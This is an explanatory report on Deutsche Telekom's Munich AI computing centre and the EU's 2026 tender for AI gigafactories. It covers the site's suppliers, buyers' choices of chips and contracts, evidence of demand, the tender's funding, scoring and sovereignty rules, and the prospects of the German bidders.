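The project could in principle have applied for free time on JUPITER, but training a model of this size takes a great deal of it. If Soofi used all 100 billion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 9 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb from the first section. At 40 per cent efficiency, that is about 2.8 million GPU-hours on B200s, or nearly four months on 1,000 of them. With a commercial contract, a project can reserve the same chips for the whole period.

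### Who supplies and controls each layer

Telekom sells the service, but several companies stand behind it.

| Layer | Company | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and racks | Polarise | builds and operates the specialised infrastructure |
| Servers and chips | Nvidia, Polarise | Nvidia supplies the chips, Polarise installs and runs the hardware |
| Network, security and cloud platform | Telekom, mainly through T-Systems | connects the site, runs the platform and sells capacity |
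| AI software | Nvidia | provides AI Enterprise for AI applications and Omniverse for digital twins |
| Business software | SAP | provides its Business Technology Platform and applications |
| Engineering software | Siemens, PhysicsX | provide simulation tools |

The division of work between Telekom and Polarise is not entirely clear. In June 2025, Telekom said that it would be responsible for data centres and operations. Polarise (2025) describes itself as the builder and operator of the specialised infrastructure, from the first concept to the rack, and heise online also reports that Polarise operates the hardware. Both accounts can be true if Polarise runs the hardware and Telekom is responsible to the customer for the service.

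The companies have not said in their announcements who legally owns the building or the chips. If Telekom leases either, a customer who plans to stay for years should find out what happens to its own contract when the lease ends.

### What a buyer has to decide

According to Abolhassan, Telekom sells capacity in three forms: GPUs alone, GPUs with pre-trained models from Telekom's T Cloud, or a managed service in which T-Systems also runs the system. Renting GPUs alone suits a company with its own AI engineers. T-Systems expects many medium-sized companies to need advice, because turning a general model into an industrial application is difficult. T-Systems offered about 40 models in November.

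The choice of chip depends on the job. The startup from the previous section, for example, has fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model and now wants to offer it to machine builders. In 16-bit form, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on one B200, which has about 180 gigabytes of memory, but needs two RTX cards with 96 gigabytes each. Compressed to 8 bits, it takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one RTX card.

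To produce a token, a chip has to read the whole model from its memory once. An RTX card reads about 1.6 terabytes a second, enough for about 23 tokens a second in a single conversation. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second and could produce 110. The RTX card's speed is enough for a service technician reading a repair instruction. The choice of chip matters more for training, because the chips must constantly exchange corrections, and the links between B200s in a server are more than ten times faster than those between RTX cards.

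Buyers appear to prefer the larger chips. Abolhassan said in November that demand was mainly for "Blackwell" chips and that the other class of cards was harder to sell and needed more explanation. He presumably used "Blackwell" to mean the B200s, since the RTX cards also belong to that Nvidia generation. A customer whose work suits the RTX cards may therefore find capacity sooner and have more room to negotiate.

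Customers also have to choose between reserving GPUs for a fixed period and paying only for the hours they use. Telekom advertises flexible booking, from pilot projects to critical production systems, but its announcements contain no prices. Reserving is cheaper if the share of hours in which the GPU is busy exceeds the reserved price divided by the on-demand price. If a GPU costs two euros an hour reserved and three on demand, for example, reserving is cheaper when the GPU is busy more than 67 per cent of the time.

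The startup would probably reserve capacity, since its service has to run around the clock. At three dollars an hour, the rate Granted used to value public computing time, one GPU costs about 26,000 dollars a year. A backup GPU would double that. Because the first stage is full, the startup should also ask for a guaranteed starting date.

The servers are in Germany, and Telekom promises to process data only according to European standards. A customer with sensitive designs should have the contract specify who can log in to the machines, including staff at Polarise and other subcontractors, and who holds the encryption keys. The chips and some of the software come from an American supplier, which is one reason the sovereignty of such sites is disputed.

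### How far "sold out" goes

Telekom said at the opening in February that customers were using more than a third of the capacity. Because the rooms were unfinished, it is unclear whether that meant a third of the installed chips or of the planned total. By May, the Blackwell capacity had sold out and Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, was considering an expansion, according to TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity*. Abolhassan said in November that the company was sold out.

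Capacity can be sold out without all the chips being in use. Telekom would count 100 reserved GPUs as sold even if the customer left half of them idle. Press reports describe the first stage as fully used, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) dates this to shortly after the launch, but these reports rely on Telekom's announcement. Abolhassan's remark about the harder-to-sell cards also leaves some doubt about whether every RTX card has a customer.

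Several of the named customers are also partners. Siemens and PhysicsX supply software for the cloud, Agile Robots supplied robots for its construction, and Perplexity already worked with Telekom. They may well pay the full price, but they are weaker evidence of demand than customers with no other tie to the project. Daimler Truck is better evidence, and so is Soofi, which chose Telekom through a tender. Telekom has not published how much capacity any of them rents, and there is no independent figure for the site's utilisation.

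The expansion is probably the best evidence that demand is real, since Telekom is spending its own money on it. Abolhassan said he could fill another six or seven floors, and that money, land and even electricity were available. He said those who offer them always ask whether Telekom can find enough customers to earn the money back. The expansion will fill the Tucherpark site, and Telekom is planning a third stage. It has not decided whether to invest in a gigafactory, where it would have to find customers for several times as many chips.

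## Bidding for an EU AI gigafactory

EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Companies will build and run these data centres, and EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy some of the computing time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

The legal basis is Council Regulation 2026/150 of January 2026, which added gigafactories to EuroHPC's mission. The European Commission had already tested interest in 2025 and received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The EU raised the planned number of sites to seven because of this strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

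### What the public side buys

The EU and the member states pay for computing time in instalments over five years, at a price based on the winning bid. The consortium finances the building, the equipment and the running costs. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the EU and the member states act as an anchor customer, a large buyer whose early commitment helps the consortium raise the rest of the money.

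The computing time comes with software and support. Half of the time in Lot 1 (medium-scale sites) and 60 per cent in Lot 2 (large-scale sites) is for a managed platform on which developers train and adapt models. The rest is for finished services, such as ready-to-use models for public authorities and small companies without AI developers.

| | Lot 1 (medium-scale) | Lot 2 (large-scale) |
|---|---|---|
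| Planned number of winners | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum in Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum in Phase 2 (total) | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site, Phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, Phase 2 (not yet committed) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| National money | at least as much as the EU pays | at least as much as the EU pays |
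| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

A bid may combine several sites, in one country or more, as long as one of them reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents.

The number of actual chips needed is much smaller. EuroHPC converts chips into H100-equivalents with an index that combines their speeds at several levels of precision, from 32 bits down to 4. A B200 counts as 3.2 H100s, although it is only a little over twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks counts as 4.55, so about 8,800 of them would meet the Phase 1 minimum in Lot 2, and 22,000 would meet the Phase 2 minimum.

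### How much of the money is firm

*EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) described nearly 10 billion euros of public funding as available. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the committed sum at only about one billion. That matches the EU's share of Phase 1, which is 100 million euros for each of four sites and 200 million for each of three. Matching national money brings the committed total to about two billion euros.

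The other eight billion, half of it from the EU, is an estimate for Phase 2. The EU's half depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which was still under negotiation when the tender opened. EuroHPC will also need a successor organisation to spend the money.

Even in Phase 1, a winner may get less than the sums in the table. The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, not including the building. To receive the full 200 million euros, a Lot 2 consortium has to spend 1.18 billion euros on equipment. At 60,000 euros per chip, the previous section's estimate for Telekom's expansion, 8,800 GB300s would cost about 530 million euros, and the EU could pay no more than 90 million. Storage and networking would raise both figures, but a bidder who wants the full amount probably still has to build well beyond the minimum.

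The cap also limits the total over both phases. A Lot 2 site would need equipment worth 5.9 billion euros to receive the full one billion from the EU. EuroHPC estimates the entire investment in a gigafactory at four to five billion euros or more.

### Who can bid

A single company or a consortium can bid. EuroHPC prefers bidders to set up a separate company for the project, and that company must exist before the deadline. Each bid needs a coordinator that leads the project and is controlled by EU owners. Veto rights, board seats and financial ties count as control, as does a majority of the shares. An American company can join a consortium, but neither it nor its German subsidiary can be the coordinator.

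The experience requirements are modest for projects of this size. The members need a combined average annual turnover of more than 200 million euros. Within the past three years, they must have built and operated data centres of at least five megawatts and earned at least five million euros from AI computing services.

The host country can be a bigger obstacle, because it has to promise in writing to match the EU's funding and may limit that promise to the best bid on its territory. If Germany set that limit, only one German bid could win, even if the second-best German bid scored higher than winning bids from other countries.

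### Power and the grid connection

A bidder has to show that its site will have enough electricity. In Phase 1, EuroHPC expects the computers to have a supply of 15 to 30 megawatts in Lot 1 and 20 to 50 megawatts in Lot 2. In Phase 2, the minimum rises to 120 megawatts for Lot 1 and 150 megawatts for Lot 2. Only 85 to 90 per cent of a grid connection's capacity normally reaches the computers, so a Lot 2 site needs a connection of about 170 megawatts for Phase 2.

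The bid must include agreements with the grid operator that give dates for each increase in power, and studies showing that the network can supply the power. It also needs a construction schedule covering transformers and other parts with long delivery times. Batteries and generators should keep the site running for 48 to 72 hours without the grid.

The newest chips may need much less power than the tender requires. The 22,000 GB300s in the earlier example would fill about 305 racks and, at roughly 140 kilowatts per rack, draw 43 megawatts, not counting storage and other equipment. EuroHPC accepts less than the required 150 megawatts if the bidder can justify it. A bidder with a weak grid connection would therefore benefit from doing this calculation early, while one with a strong connection can use the spare power to offer more chips.

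### How EuroHPC ranks the bids

Independent experts first judge a bid's quality. Technical merit and financial feasibility count for 40 per cent each, and the expected benefit to Europe for 20 per cent. A bid needs at least 60 of 100 points in each category. It must also meet minimums within the categories, such as five of the eight points for power supply.

EuroHPC then calculates the final score:

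Final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

The price is for one hour of one H100-equivalent. The cheapest bid gets 100 points, and a bid 25 per cent more expensive gets 80.

A Lot 2 bid that offers only the minimum computing capacity gets 10 of the 50 points for scale. A bid with 70,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 200,000 in Phase 2 gets all 50, which adds 10 points to its final score. If the two bids are otherwise equal, the smaller bidder can catch up on price only if the larger one charges about two thirds more.

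The price offered for Phase 1 also determines what the public side pays for Phase 2. Of that price, 80 per cent is adjusted for inflation and the market price of renting AI chips, and 20 per cent stays fixed. If rental prices halved while general prices rose by 10 per cent, the public side would pay 64 per cent of the original price. This protects the operator from part of the fall in rental prices.

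### Deadlines and start of operation

EuroHPC set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for both lots, then postponed it to 3 December. It had received no bids by the first extension, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts tend to submit shortly before the deadline.

On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to approve their contributions. It also told bidders in both lots to resubmit through new links, because it would disregard any drafts or bids already in the system. At the end of November, it moved the Lot 2 deadline to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, as El Derecho reported.

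The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, which looks tight for Lot 1. Each winner has up to 18 months from signing the contract to start operating, so a consortium that signs in April 2027 would have to open its gigafactory by October 2028. Once money for Phase 2 is available, the operator has another 12 months to expand.

### The German field

No German consortium had publicly confirmed a bid by early December. What is known comes from statements of interest and press reports.

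Deutsche Telekom has been the most open about its plans. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company would prefer Bavaria if it built a gigafactory. He said neither the site nor the power supply was the main obstacle, and that the project could reach hundreds of megawatts. But Telekom had not decided whether to invest, according to Bernhard.

In July, Rhein-Zeitung also named Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the Schwarz Group, as a contender. The group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and in November 2025 it began building an 11-billion-euro data centre in Lübbenau, south of Berlin. Polarise, Telekom's partner in Munich, has its own consortium.

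The construction company Hochtief was preparing a bid for a large site and negotiating with Vodafone, according to an Unternehmen-Heute report of 20 October 2026 that cites the newspaper Handelsblatt. Hochtief's Spanish parent, ACS, is planning its own bid in Spain with Telefónica and Santander. Hochtief and ACS can compete only if they prepare their bids independently.

Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos have since left Hochtief's consortium, Unternehmen-Heute reported on 3 December, again citing Handelsblatt, which relied on three insiders. All three companies declined to comment. Hochtief can still look for new partners, but it has less than four weeks before the deadline. It will need one that can run AI services, since the public side wants more than a building and chips. EuroHPC normally rejects a bid if the consortium's members change after the deadline, so any other partners with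 doubts also have a reason to leave now.

A joint German bid might have avoided some of this competition. Telekom, Schwarz and Ionos were among the companies that discussed one in 2025, but they could not agree.

The federal government wants at least one gigafactory in Germany. It pressed for a German winner on the day the tender opened, according to *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026). It is unclear how much money the government has set aside. If the EU paid its maximum, a large site would require at least 200 million euros in national money for Phase 1, and up to 800 million more for Phase 2. A medium-scale site would require half as much.

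### Höttges's objection

Höttges said in November that the tender had disappointed Telekom. He said the originally planned utilisation of 30 to 35 per cent applied only to the computing part, so a gigafactory would reach 10 to 15 per cent at most. He also said operators had to reserve 60 per cent of their capacity for the public side, which would leave expensive chips idle. Telekom's investors could not currently finance this.

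Utilisation is the share of available computing hours that customers use and pay for. It matters because most of a data centre's costs stay the same whether the chips are busy or not. Suppose 40,000 chips cost 400 million euros a year, including the equipment, building, electricity and staff. Together they offer 350 million chip-hours a year. The operator then has to charge the following prices to cover its costs:

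| Utilisation | Price per sold chip-hour |
|---|---|
| 80% | about €1.40 |
| 35% | about €3.30 |
| 12.5% | about €9.10 |

The annual cost is an assumption, but the ratios between prices would be the same at any cost. An operator at 12.5 per cent utilisation has to charge more than six times as much as one at 80 per cent, and few customers would pay that.

Höttges's figure of 30 to 35 per cent probably adds the EU's 17 per cent to an equal share from the member states. These percentages apply only to the cost of the equipment, and the site also has to pay for the building, electricity and staff. If equipment accounts for half of all costs over five years, the EU and the member states together cover 17 per cent of the total. If the site breaks even at 80 per cent utilisation and charges every customer the same price, that contribution would buy about 14 per cent of the available hours.

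So 10 to 15 per cent is a realistic estimate of the public share, but utilisation can be higher because the operator can sell the remaining hours to companies, which the tender encourages. The price of €9.10 would apply only if the operator found almost no other customers.

In the tender specifications, 60 per cent is the share of the public side's own computing time that goes to the managed platform in Lot 2, which does not match the claim about reserving 60 per cent of capacity. Public jobs run alongside those of other customers. The public side may ask for a large block of chips to train a very big model, which could force the operator to keep some free, but the operator only has to provide the block if it can. The framework contract, which sets the service levels, could still include stricter duties.

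The EU limits its purchases because it wants gigafactories to survive without permanent subsidies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) argues that an anchor customer reduces investors' risk and should help bring in more than 20 billion euros of private money. Telekom's sold-out site in Munich suggests that there are customers.

Höttges still has a point about financing. In the example, the operator has to sell another 66 per cent of its hours, or about 231 million a year, to reach 80 per cent utilisation. Banks can rely on the public contract for five years, but they have to trust the operator's forecast for most of the rest. The bidder must also present a binding plan for Phase 2, although the public money for it is not yet certain. A consortium that already has long-term contracts with large customers would be in a much stronger position.

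### What sovereignty means in the tender

EuroHPC defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep control of the gigafactory. Most of the detailed rules concern control. The site must be in the EU, and data about its operation must stay there and be subject to a member state's law. Staff of the coordinator or the host company must run the essential systems from within the EU. The consortium may not subcontract core technical work or data processing to companies based outside the EU.

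These rules are partly a response to American law, which can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. European control of the operator reduces this risk, regardless of who made the chips.

Critics object that the gigafactories will still depend on American technology. Stan points out that the chips remain American, and all 11 entries in EuroHPC's own index are from American companies (eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google). Bidders may propose other chips, but they must calculate the index scores for those themselves. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware.

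EuroHPC wants to reduce dependence on non-European technology gradually. It expects bidders to have European cloud and AI software running within four years of opening, and encourages them to consider European chips for Phase 2. The incentive is fairly weak. Although sovereignty also plays a part in other criteria, the one for European technology and strategic autonomy is worth only 6 of the 100 points in the final score, compared with 25 for price.

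If the United States restricted chip exports, a gigafactory's existing chips would keep working, but the operator could have trouble replacing them or adding more. European ownership would not solve that problem. Buying from several suppliers would help only if the restrictions did not cover all American manufacturers.

The tender also allows American cloud companies to rent a large part of a gigafactory and run their own services there. These services are exempt from the general sovereignty rules, but the operator still has to screen all users. EuroHPC allows this because large customers can help fill a site early, and it asks bidders for a plan to reach more European users over time. A consortium that turned such customers away would be more independent, but it would have to find other buyers for that capacity.
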